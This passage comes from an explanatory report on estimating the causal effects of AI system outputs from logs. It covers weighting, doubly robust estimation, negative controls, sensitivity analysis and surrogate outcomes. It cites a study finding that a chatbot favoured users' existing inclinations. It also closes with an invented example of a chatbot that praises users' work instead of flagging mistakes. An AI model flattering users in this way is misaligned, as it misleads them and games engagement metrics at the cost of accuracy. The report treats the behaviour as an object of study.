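| Asked a follow-up question | 400 of 750 (53%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |
| Did not ask | 200 of 250 (80%) | 575 of 750 (77%) |
| All users | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

The bottom row correctly shows a benefit of ten percentage points. Adjusting for the follow-up question makes the detailed reply look about three points worse in both groups. The users who still ask after a detailed reply are all beginners, whereas a third of those who ask after a brief one are experts.

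This table has the same pattern as the one for mild and severe patients, but its bottom row is correct, unlike the earlier table's. The analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone whether to adjust, and has to know that severity came before the advice and that the follow-up question came after the reply.

In a longer conversation, a user's second message is a result of the first reply and a possible confounder for the second, so an analyst has to adjust for it when studying the second reply but not the first. An ordinary regression that includes both replies can't adjust for the message in one case and not the other, but weighting can. The analyst estimates each reply's propensity using only what came before it, then multiplies the resulting weights.

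A simpler option is to study only the first reply. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) analyzed 10,019 conversations to see whether a chatbot favoured what users were already inclined to do. Because the chatbot's arguments depended partly on what participants told it, the study also examined its replies to 60 standard opening messages covering 30 tasks. The chatbot gave more arguments for the user's inclination in 24 tasks and more against it in two. Participants' later messages could not have affected that result, but it does not show how the chatbot behaves later in a conversation.

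### Three ways to adjust

Let D = 1 if the person follows the advice. Let m₁(X) be the average outcome for cases with context X when people follow the advice, and m₀(X) the average when they don't. Let e(X) be the propensity to follow the advice.

*Stratification* calculates m₁ and m₀ separately for each kind of case, as in the standardization formula. When there are too many kinds to do this, *regression* estimates them with a model:

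effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [m₁(Xᵢ) − m₀(Xᵢ)]

Adjusting with an outcome model requires the model to be right. If risk rises steeply with age and the model assumes a gentle slope, part of the effect of age can look like an effect of the AI's advice.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* uses a model of the action instead:

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [DᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Dᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ))]

Unlike a randomized output, a doctor's decision has no logged probability, so the analyst has to estimate that probability correctly.

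In the invented hospital, doctors followed the advice in 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. Where the doctor followed the advice, a mild case therefore gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and a severe case gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. Where the doctor did not follow it, the two weights are swapped.

| | Bad outcomes, mild | Bad outcomes, severe | Weighted total | Rate among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 10 × 5 = 50 | 280 × 1.25 = 350 | 400 | 20% |
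| Advice not followed | 80 × 1.25 = 100 | 80 × 5 = 400 | 500 | 25% |

After weighting, the apparent harm of 13 points becomes the true benefit of five. Weighting works because it makes each group resemble the whole hospital, with 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe patients. In a real log, analysts can check whether it has worked by comparing the groups' recorded traits after weighting. If the groups still differ in age, for example, the propensity model needs revision.

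The *doubly robust* estimator combines both models. It starts with the regression estimate and uses the weights to correct the outcome model's errors:

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [m₁(Xᵢ) − m₀(Xᵢ) + Dᵢ(Yᵢ − m₁(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Dᵢ)(Yᵢ − m₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ))]

With enough data, the doubly robust estimator gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the weighting model is right. Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a bad outcome for 29% of patients if the doctor follows the advice and 16% if not. The first part of the formula then gives 13 points of harm. With the correct weights, the rates are 20% and 25%, so the first prediction is nine points too high and the second is nine points too low. Correcting for both errors gives the right estimate, 13 − 9 − 9 = −5 points.

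Now suppose the outcome model is right but the propensity model wrongly gives every case a 50% chance. The outcome model's errors average zero within each kind of case, so weighting them wrongly adds no bias, and the estimate is again −5. If both models ignore severity, the estimate goes back to 13 points of harm.

The estimator also suits machine learning, because its bias depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors. If each model is off by about a tenth, the resulting bias is closer to a hundredth. Analysts usually predict each case with models trained on other cases, so the models can't have memorized that case's outcome.

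The name "doubly robust" can give false confidence, because it refers only to mistakes in the two models. If the log doesn't record severity, neither model can be right, and all three methods will be wrong.

### When a fixed rule chose the output

All three methods also require overlap, which disappears when an alert follows a fixed rule. For example, if the alert appears whenever a patient's risk score is 4 or more, the propensity for seeing it is always 0 or 1, and weighting requires dividing by zero.

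Regression can still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating. Suppose patients with scores of 1, 2 and 3 get no alert, and 5%, 10% and 20% of them, respectively, have bad outcomes. Patients with a score of 4 all get an alert, and 30% have bad outcomes. If risk doubles with each point, 40% of the patients with a score of 4 would have had bad outcomes without the alert, so the alert prevented ten per 100 patients. A straight line fitted to the first three rates instead predicts about 27%, which implies that the alert caused about three bad outcomes per 100 patients. Since no patient with a score of 4 went without an alert, there is no way to tell from the log which estimate is closer to the truth.

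If a system follows a fixed rule but gives different outputs for two patients with the same logged record, it must have used something missing from the log, such as a doctor's note or an earlier version of the record. That information may also predict the outcome, so the apparent overlap (comparable patients getting different outputs) is a sign of confounding.

Even when a fixed rule determines which cases get an alert, analysts can study whether following the alert helps, because doctors may respond differently to the same alert. To estimate the effect of showing the alert, they need another design, such as regression discontinuity.

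### When the output is text

Almost no two language model responses are identical, so no log will contain enough copies of one response to estimate its effect. Analysts instead study features that many responses share, such as length, tone or whether the response includes a warning. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) use the term "codebook function" for the rule that turns a text into such features. People or software can apply this rule.

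The codebook can leave out something important. Egami and colleagues give the example of political biographies that are all coded as mentioning military service, although one also says the candidate was dishonourably discharged. They assume that anything the codebook leaves out either doesn't affect readers or is unrelated to the features it records.

If researchers choose features after seeing the outcomes and have enough features to choose from, some will seem to matter by chance. Egami and colleagues therefore develop the codebook on one part of the data and estimate effects on the rest.

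Features also tend to occur together. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on whether chatbots shift people's values, found that the median first reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. In a log that combined these models, comparing long and short replies would also mean comparing the models. Length did not predict the shift in values in that experiment, but it might matter for other outcomes.

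Randomly assigning texts to readers makes the readers comparable but not the texts. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) point out that negative campaign advertisements may also differ from positive ones in other ways, such as whether they discuss policy. In 28 of the 29 survey experiments they reviewed, each condition had only one text, so even an unconfounded result might not apply to other wordings. They recommend using many texts for each condition and adjusting for the other features that vary between the texts.

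Adjusting for everything in a text by using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, fails when the text determines the treatment. Gui and Veitch (2022) explain this problem in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. Suppose we want to know whether polite emails get faster replies. The text of an email determines whether it is polite, so once we adjust for the whole text, the propensity is 0 or 1 and there is no overlap between polite and impolite emails. A less detailed embedding can preserve overlap but leaves some confounding, a trade-off described by Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*.

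The usual solution is to keep the information that predicts the outcome and discard what predicts only the feature under study. Gui and Veitch train a model to predict each text's outcome with and without the feature, then adjust for those two predictions instead of the whole text. Feldman and colleagues remove from each text's embedding whatever they can predict from the feature. This greatly reduced bias in their simulations, but they generated the outcomes from the cleaned embeddings, which favoured their method.

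### Using a language model's internal representation

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use the numbers that a language model computes internally as it writes. They applied their method to test whether a military background raised voters' ratings of congressional candidates. The data came from an earlier experiment in which voters read randomly assigned candidate biographies and rated each candidate from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Biographies that mention military service may also differ in length, education or family details.

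Imai and Nakamura asked Llama 3, an open model, to repeat each biography word for word, and saved 4,096 numbers from its last layer. They trained a neural network to compress these numbers into a summary that helped predict the ratings. They did not train the summary to predict military background, because that would have destroyed the overlap. They then estimated the propensity from the summary and applied the doubly robust formula.

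| Method | Estimated effect of a military background | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | +4.9 points | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Older method, outcome model only | −4.3 points | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| Gui and Veitch's method | +45.7 points | 33.7 to 57.7 |

The methods all used the same 5,291 ratings, yet their estimates differed even in sign. With the older methods, every estimated propensity was below 1% or above 99%, so there was almost no overlap. An effect of 46 points on a 100-point scale is hard to believe, and the new method's estimate of 4.9 is more plausible. But nobody knows the true effect, so plausibility is weak evidence that the new estimate is correct.

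Imai and Nakamura's simulations give better evidence, because there they knew the true effect. Their method was accurate when the feature was distinct from the confounding features. When the feature and the confounding features shared many keywords, every method did badly, including theirs. If a chatbot's warm replies are almost always long, no method can reliably separate the effect of warmth from the effect of length.

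This approach could also work for logs from a closed model, because an open model can repeat the logged responses. But the voters in this experiment received biographies at random, whereas a chatbot's users receive replies to prompts they wrote themselves.

### When the prompt is the confounder

A prompt influences the reply and often contains information about how the case will turn out. For example, a user who describes severe symptoms may get a longer reply and also be more likely to end up in hospital. The prompt text is then a confounder, and adjusting for it is safe because it comes before the reply. The analyst can reduce the text to features such as severity, or to a summary that predicts the outcome.

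Overlap can still fail. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, questions about work tend to get formal replies. If a log contains almost no informal replies to such questions, the analyst can't estimate from it how informal replies would have done. The analyst can restrict the comparison to prompts that received both kinds of reply, but the result will apply only to those prompts. The same problem affects reward models trained on such logs.

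Adjusting for text also can't account for what people left out of it. Egami and colleagues studied 113,424 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to see which features of a complaint led companies to respond promptly. They chose the features using 10% of the complaints and estimated their effects using the other 90%. Detailed complaints were more likely to get a prompt response, and complaints about debt collectors were less likely.

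Egami and colleagues warn that people who write certain kinds of complaints may also be less able to help the agency pursue them. Members of minority groups may write more often about particular topics and also face slower responses. Egami and colleagues think many of the estimated effects are too large for such confounding to explain entirely, but no one can confirm this from the complaints alone. Chatbot logs have the same limitation, because two people can type an identical question about chest pain when only one has already called an ambulance.

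## Testing how far an adjusted estimate can be trusted

Analysts can't tell from an adjusted estimate whether the log is missing an important confounder, however carefully they adjusted. But researchers occasionally have both an experiment and a log of people who chose their own treatment. They can adjust the log without using the experiment's results, then check whether the two estimates agree.

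### Adjusted logs checked against experiments

The economist Robert LaLonde made this kind of check famous in 1986. An experiment had offered job training at random to people with very poor job prospects, and the program raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with men from two national surveys and adjusted for differences between them and the trainees. Many of the new estimates were large and negative. In 1975, before the program, the trainees had earned about $3,000 on average, and the men in the two surveys $14,000 and $19,000.

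*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reanalyzed data on a subset of these men with modern methods. The experiment put their average gain at $1,794. With one survey as the comparison group, every method gave a positive estimate, and several came close to that figure. But the same methods also showed large losses in 1975 earnings, which training could not have caused because it had not yet begun. The close match was therefore probably luck. Errors for individual men also cancelled out in the average. One method that matched the average gave individual effects from −$5,667 to $7,102, while the experimental data gave −$236 to $3,817. Because averages can hide such errors, *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) lists several methods that compare experimental and observational results within subgroups.

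With the other survey, the methods largely agreed once Imbens and Xu dropped men without close counterparts. The estimates were all negative, while the experiment showed a gain of $306, but the samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an estimate is right, because they all adjust for the same variables and can all be biased by the same missing ones.

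Facebook advertising is a closer parallel to AI outputs, because software decides who sees what. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon et al., 2019) compared adjusted estimates with the results of 15 experiments. The adjusted estimates were generally too high, and in half the experiments every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and over 5,000 facts about each user. To imitate an ordinary log, they ignored the randomized control groups and compared people who saw an ad with people who were eligible but didn't see it. In the median experiment, ads raised purchases by 5%. The median estimate was 24% with a doubly robust method and 64% with propensity score matching. For page views and other early signs of interest, the increase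 was 29% in the experiments, 83% with the doubly robust method and 173% with matching.

The doubly robust method was more accurate than a raw comparison in about four fifths of cases, but it removed at least half the error in only about half to two thirds of them. Gordon and colleagues attribute the remaining error more to the data than to the models. Facebook's software picks ads using details of each auction that the company doesn't keep, so researchers can't tell from the log why one person saw an ad and a similar person didn't.

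Adjusting with rich data worked much better in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017). Facebook had randomly hidden some posts in which a user's friend shared a link. Users who saw a friend's post were 6.8 times as likely to share the link as users from whom Facebook hid it. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the second group with users who had simply not come across the post.

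| Adjusted for | Estimated ratio | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | About 22 | 231% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All 3,719 columns of data | 7.4 | Under 10% |

Friends share interests, so a user whose friend posts a link was already more likely to post it. Past sharing from the same website predicts those interests well, while age and gender predict little, and adjusting for past sharing alone removed most of the bias. No adjustment helped much for websites that few people had shared before, because there was hardly any past behaviour to adjust for, and the same problem arises with a newly released AI tool.

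An adjusted estimate can match an experiment's result for one outcome but not for another, even in the same log. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on an undisclosed Windows feature for a random set of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) reproduced the experiment's result for a general measure of performance, although badly tuned machine-learning models did no better than a raw comparison. Every method failed to reproduce the result for the outcome the feature targeted. The experiment showed that the feature lowered the chance of that outcome by 43 percentage points, but the best adjusted estimate was a reduction of 54 points.

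### Evidence on AI tools

The figures for AI coding tools come from separate studies, so they are harder to compare. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review) in their heaviest weeks of using Copilot, which suggests code as people work, than in weeks without it. The analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another and held coding time and browser time fixed.

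*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports a 26.1% gain from a randomized field experiment and the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial. The gap between Heilman and colleagues' 40.5% and either figure does not measure confounding. METR timed single tasks, whereas Heilman's team compared pull requests per week with coding time held constant, so their figure leaves out any time Copilot saves.

Confounding can also make an AI tool look worse than it is. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 new customer-service agents an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with poor customer ratings beforehand used the assistant more, so comparing heavy users with light users in the logs would tend to understate its benefit. Using the random assignment, Ni and colleagues found that access raised ratings by 0.042 points on a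 five-point scale and estimated that use raised them by 0.184 points.

### Looking for effects that cannot exist

Without an experiment, an analyst can still run the same analysis on a *negative control*, a case where the true effect must be zero. A negative-control outcome is one that the output cannot have affected, just as training cannot have affected the trainees' earlier earnings. A negative-control exposure is one that cannot have changed the outcome, such as taking the placebo pills in the Coronary Drug Project. If the analysis finds an effect, the cause must be confounding, chance or some other error.

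Suppose an AI system recommends home visits by a nurse for 2,000 patients. Staff follow the recommendation for 1,000 of them and not for the other 1,000, and the two groups match on every recorded trait.

| Patients with an emergency visit | Followed | Not followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 90 days after the recommendation | 12% | 18% | −6 points |
| In the 90 days before it | 15% | 19% | −4 points |

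The recommendation seems to prevent six emergency visits per 100 patients, but the same comparison shows four fewer emergency visits per 100 even before the recommendation was made. Perhaps staff more often arranged visits for patients who lived with a relative, and the relative dealt with small problems at home. If the earlier gap would have lasted without the recommendation, the real benefit is two fewer emergency visits per 100 patients. Subtracting the earlier gap is called difference-in-differences, and it needs the same assumption of parallel trends.

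The analyst could instead adjust for earlier emergency visits. That is sensible, but those visits can then no longer serve as a test, because the groups will match on them whether or not they differ in other ways. The analyst would need a second negative control, perhaps visits in an even earlier period that the adjustment leaves out.

A passed test is reassuring only if the suspected confounder also affects the control. For example, past dental appointments are probably unrelated to whether a patient lives with a relative, so they would be a poor control for that confounder. The sample must also be large enough to detect the bias. With 1,000 patients in each group, this test could easily miss a two-point bias.

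Heilman and colleagues ran several such tests. Using Microsoft's other Copilot tools, in programs such as Word and Excel, should not produce code, and engineers had only about 3% more pull requests in weeks when they used these tools heavily. An engineer's use of the coding tool was associated with just 1–2% more pull requests from teammates, so shared deadlines are unlikely to explain the increase in the engineer's own. Using the coding tool in one week did not predict more pull requests the week before.

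These results are evidence against confounding by general enthusiasm for AI or by busy periods for a whole team. They do not rule out confounding by weeks in which one engineer has routine work that is quick to finish and suits Copilot. The measure of use also counts suggestions, and an engineer who writes more code in an hour may simply trigger more of them.

Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that engineers weren't writing more code by reviewing less. But if Copilot does little to speed up reviewing, the number of reviews is a failed negative control, and the increase may reflect unusually productive weeks in which engineers would have written and reviewed more code anyway.

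In the Alibaba experiment, 17.9% of the agents with access never used the assistant, and Ni and colleagues found that access had no significant effect on them. This supports the assumption that access affects outcomes only through use. However, the log counted a suggestion as used only if the agent sent or copied it. Some agents may have read a suggestion and typed the same idea in their own words. If so, some of the benefit came from chats recorded as unassisted, and the estimated effect of recorded use is too large.

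### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* starts from the possibility that something is missing and works out how much it would matter. A popular summary is the *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. If RR is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, with the larger risk on top, then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the home visits, RR is 18% / 12% = 1.5, so the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 2.37. To explain away the whole result, living alone might have to be 2.37 times as common among patients whose recommendation staff did not follow, and also multiply the risk of an emergency visit by 2.37. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. Applying the same formula to the limit of the 95% confidence interval closest to no effect gives about 1.7, so a weaker confounder could make the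 result indistinguishable from chance.

John Ioannidis and other critics object that the E-value doesn't indicate which confounders are likely. It depends only on the risk ratio, so two studies that report the same ratio get the same E-value, even if one adjusted for 40 good variables and the other for none. It also doesn't account for missing outcomes or other sources of error.

An ordinary variable can be strong enough to overcome an E-value that sounds safe, as severity was in the invented hospital from the start of this report. Without severity in the log, following the advice appeared to raise bad outcomes from 16% to 29%, a ratio of 1.81 with an E-value of about 3, even though following it actually reduced them. Severe cases were four times as common where doctors followed the advice, and severity multiplied the risk of a bad outcome by at least four.

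Young and Dillon use an alternative that allows a comparison with variables in the log:

largest possible bias = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y² is the share of the remaining unexplained variation in the outcome that the hidden confounder would explain. C_D² measures how much it would improve predictions of who received the treatment. ρ, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how closely its influences on the outcome and the treatment are correlated, and S is a scale factor calculated from the data. For the home visits, S is about 0.71. If ρ is 0.5, the confounder would need a C_Y × C_D of about 0.17 to erase the six-point benefit, for example with C_Y² and C_D² both at 17%.

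The analyst can then leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how strong a confounder it would have been if hidden. If the strongest, age, reaches only 3%, a hidden confounder at 17% would be surprising. This comparison depends on which variables were recorded. If they are all weak confounders, a hidden one may be much stronger.

This method can also make a biased estimate look reliable. For the targeted Windows outcome, Young and Dillon calculated that a hidden confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome to reduce the estimate to zero. For the general outcome, 1.3% was enough. The targeted estimate therefore looked more robust, even though it was wrong by 11 points and the general estimate was right. The targeted effect was too large for any plausible confounder to erase, but a confounder could still exaggerate it. An analyst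 who cares about the size of an effect should calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to reduce the estimate to the smallest worthwhile effect.

Another warning sign for Young and Dillon was that, among computers with the feature switched on, their recorded variables predicted the targeted outcome hardly better than guessing (AUC 0.54). Adjusting for variables that barely predict an outcome cannot remove much confounding.

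### What the log shows with no assumptions about confounding

An analyst can also refuse to guess and calculate every effect that fits the data. These limits are called *bounds*. The average outcome if staff followed every recommendation is

E[Y(1)] = Pr(D = 1) × E[Y | D = 1] + Pr(D = 0) × E[Y(1) | D = 0]

The log supplies everything except the last average, the risk the other patients would have faced with a home visit. For a yes-or-no outcome, that risk must be between 0 and 100%. In the invented log, staff followed half the recommendations, so E[Y(1)] is between 0.5 × 12% = 6% and 6% + 50% = 56%. By the same reasoning, E[Y(0)] is between 9% and 59%, so the effect is between 6 − 59 = −53 and 56 − 9 = +47 percentage points.

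That interval is 100 points wide, and it always will be. The unknown part of E[Y(1)] has a width of Pr(D = 0), the unknown part of E[Y(0)] has a width of Pr(D = 1), and the two add up to one. The interval also always includes zero, so a log can never establish even the direction of an effect without some assumption. Each added assumption removes part of the interval:

| Assumption | Effect on emergency visits |
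|---|---|
| None | −53 to +47 points |
| A home visit never causes an emergency visit | −53 to 0 |
| Under the same action, the followed group would have had no higher risk than the other | −6 to +47 |
| Both of the above | −6 to 0 |
| Under the same action, the groups' risks would have differed by at most 4 points | −10 to −2 |

The negative control makes some of these assumptions easier to defend. The followed group had fewer emergency visits beforehand, by four points, which suggests it was already healthier. If that difference in health explains no more than four points of the later gap, the effect is between −6 and −2 points. The claim of a benefit fails only if hidden differences could reach six points. Readers who disagree with the four-point limit can see how a different limit would change the conclusion.

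These intervals treat the percentages in the log as exact, so accounting for chance variation would widen them. Random assignment can narrow them without an assumption about who follows advice, as it did in the Dane County trial.

### Judging a claim that AI improved outcomes

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, used a formal review tool called ROBINS-I to rate non-randomized studies on confounding, selection of participants, missing data and other sources of bias. A reader with less time can work through the questions below.

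*Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025), a paper from LinkedIn, makes a good test case. It reports that AI recommendations to LinkedIn's sales staff raised the company's primary metrics by 59.96%. LinkedIn estimated this effect without randomizing, using difference-in-differences with six months of data before the launch and six months after.

1. **What is the comparison?** LinkedIn compared the AI system with an older one, so the result doesn't show how much better either is than no system.
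2. **What improved, and by how much in absolute terms?** The main measure was a proxy called Net Ratio. A 60% rise in a small number may be worth little, and a proxy can rise without the outcome that matters.
3. **Who or what decided which cases got the output?** If a random draw decided, skip to the fifth question. At LinkedIn, only some of each salesperson's accounts had recommendations. If the software chose accounts that were already likely to grow, they might have pulled ahead anyway.
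4. **Which confounder would worry an expert most, and did the analysis deal with it?** A long list of other variables is no substitute. For a before-and-after claim, the worry is the existing trend, which can hide even a harmful effect, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) illustrates.
5. **Does the analysis count everyone from the same starting point?** Look for people who dropped out, cases excluded after the output appeared, and groups defined by whether people followed the advice.
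6. **Did the researchers run a test that could have embarrassed them?** LinkedIn's earlier six months would allow a search for an "effect" before the launch.
7. **How much hidden confounding could the claim survive?** Judge this against the smallest benefit that would justify the cost, not against zero.
8. **How many independent units are there?** LinkedIn analyzed pairs of salespeople and accounts, but accounts with the same salesperson are not independent. The two decimal places in 59.96% say nothing about precision, so look for a confidence interval.
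9. **Does the wording fit the design?** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) holds that observational studies typically support descriptive claims at most, such as "accounts with recommendations grew faster". That is too strict as a universal rule, since Eckles and Bakshy came within 10% of an experiment's answer. But they knew this only because they had the experiment, so "the recommendations caused the growth" needs good answers to questions 4, 6 and 7.

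## Using early measures in place of outcomes that arrive late

Random assignment removes confounding, but an experiment still cannot measure an outcome that has not happened yet. A chatbot developer may want to know whether subscribers will renew after a year, and a hospital may want to know whether patients will be alive in five years. Both usually have to decide within weeks, so they rely on a *surrogate*, an early measurement used in place of the late outcome. Examples are whether a user returns in the first week or gives a thumbs-up, and whether a reviewer approves of a treatment plan.

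*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last three days to three months. The workshop's standard problem was to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change would affect daily use six months later. Sigerson and colleagues note that developers may face the same problem when they adjust a chatbot's model or standing instructions.

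### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. If S is the surrogate, the outcome must not depend on the output once S and the context are known:

Pr(Y | A, S, X) = Pr(Y | S, X)

Suppose the surrogate is whether a user returns in week one. Similar users who return must then renew at the same rate under the old and new versions of the chatbot, and so must similar users who don't return.

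The condition fails if the output also affects the outcome in ways that don't pass through the surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise later earnings through skills that test scores don't measure. Permanent changes to a chatbot are especially likely to have such effects, because they keep affecting users after the first week.

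An unrecorded confounder of the surrogate and the outcome also breaks the condition, even in a randomized experiment. Suppose half of a chatbot's 1,000 users need it for their jobs, but the log doesn't record which half. Of those who need it, 80% return in week one and 60% renew. Of the rest, 20% return and 10% renew. Returning has no effect on renewing. The developer then tests a reminder email that raises the return rate of users who don't need it to 40% and changes nothing else.

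| Users who renewed | Returned in week one | Did not return | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 350 of 1,000 |
| With the reminder | 260 of 600 (43%) | 90 of 400 (23%) | 350 of 1,000 |

The reminder raises the return rate by ten percentage points but adds no renewals. A developer relying on past records would expect three more renewals per 100 users, because in those records users who return are 30 percentage points more likely to renew. Returning is a collider here, because both the reminder and the job lead to it. A smaller share of the people who return after a reminder therefore need the chatbot than of those who return without one.

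*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that meeting Prentice's criteria does not guarantee a causal link between the effect on the surrogate and the effect on the outcome. For example, a surrogate could pass a statistical test of the criteria in one experiment because a direct effect and a confounder cancel out, but they might not cancel out in the next.

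### Improving the surrogate while doing harm

An output can improve a surrogate that is correlated with good outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. People with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug made the arrhythmias less common, so it was approved. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

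*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, proposed by Tyler VanderWeele, for judging the danger in advance:

- Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
- Could confounding explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?
- Could the treatment change the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome in others?

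To illustrate the last possibility, suppose half of a chatbot's users are students, who never renew, and half are businesses, which renew more often if they use it early. A playful new style raises week-one return by ten percentage points among students and lowers it by four among businesses, and that drop reduces business renewals by two points. Overall, return rises by three points and renewals fall by one. This can happen even if the style affects renewals only through week-one return.

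*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes under either treatment. The new treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards or leave it unchanged. At every value of the surrogate, outcomes under the new treatment must be at least as good as under the old one. Researchers can check the shift in the surrogate with a short experiment, but to compare outcomes they need the late data that the surrogate was meant to replace.

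### Combining early measures into an index

A single early measure seldom captures all of an output's effects. Athey and colleagues combine several into a *surrogate index*, using an experiment whose late outcomes haven't arrived yet and historical records that include late outcomes. The historical records don't need to show who received the treatment.

1. In the historical data, train a model to predict the late outcome from the early measures and context: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
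2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment, using their own early measures.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treated group.

The result equals the effect on the late outcome under three assumptions. Assignment in the experiment must be unconfounded, which randomization ensures. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's condition. People with the same early measures and context must also have the same expected outcome in the historical data as in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. For example, if the price of a subscription has doubled since the historical data were collected, the old relation between early use and renewal may no longer hold. These assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome.

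Using more early measures can make Prentice's condition more plausible. Athey and colleagues compare an informative advertisement with clickbait. If the historical data come from informative advertisements, people who click often go on to buy, so a model based only on clicks will overpredict purchases from clickbait. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website should remove some of that error.

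An analyst can also allow Prentice's condition to fail by a limited amount. Suppose that, among people with the same early measures, the late outcome would differ by at most c depending on which output they received. If comparability also holds, the true effect is within c of the index's estimate. The analyst has to justify the choice of c, as with the limits on hidden confounding in the previous section.

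If the historical data do record who received the treatment, a different method can allow the treatment to affect the late outcome directly. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, explain that this method instead assumes all unrecorded confounding in those data works through the early outcomes. That assumption would fail if users who chose a feature were more likely to renew for reasons their early use did not reflect.

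### Six quarters of data in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a 1980s California program that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, an experiment randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results and tried to estimate them with a model trained on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

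| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate close to the nine-year result, while projecting the average effect so far would have given nearly double that result. The program's effect faded over time, and the index reflected this because its model estimated how much early employment usually carries over into later years.

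The index also gave a more precise estimate than waiting for the later employment data. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in the standard error, although its table shows a larger fall, from 1.2 points to 0.6. The estimate is more precise because it leaves out variation in later employment that the early records cannot predict. This gain in precision is real only if the assumptions hold. Without Prentice's condition, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

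Because Athey and colleagues had the full data, they could check the assumptions. Among people with the same first six quarters, being in the program made almost no further difference to employment, as Prentice's condition requires. The comparability assumption failed, because Riverside residents worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early records, too large a gap to be due to chance. If the gap was similar for everyone, it would have cancelled out when they used the index to compare the two Riverside groups, which may be why the estimate was still good.

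An analyst at the time could not have known that six quarters were enough, and using only four would have given 4.7 points. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have already matched long-run results, so that evaluators of the next job-training program know which early measures to collect and for how long.

### A chatbot that users return to and then leave

Suppose a developer changes a chatbot's tone, and an experiment shows that the change raises the share of users who return in week one from 60% to 64%. In past data, 70% of users who returned in week one later renewed, compared with 20% of the others. The four-point increase should therefore raise the renewal rate by two percentage points.

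But in this invented example, the lift came from the new version praising users' work instead of pointing out mistakes. Some users cancelled when they discovered the mistakes later, which lowered the renewal rate by three points both among users who had returned in week one and among those who had not.

| | Old version | New version, predicted | New version, actual |
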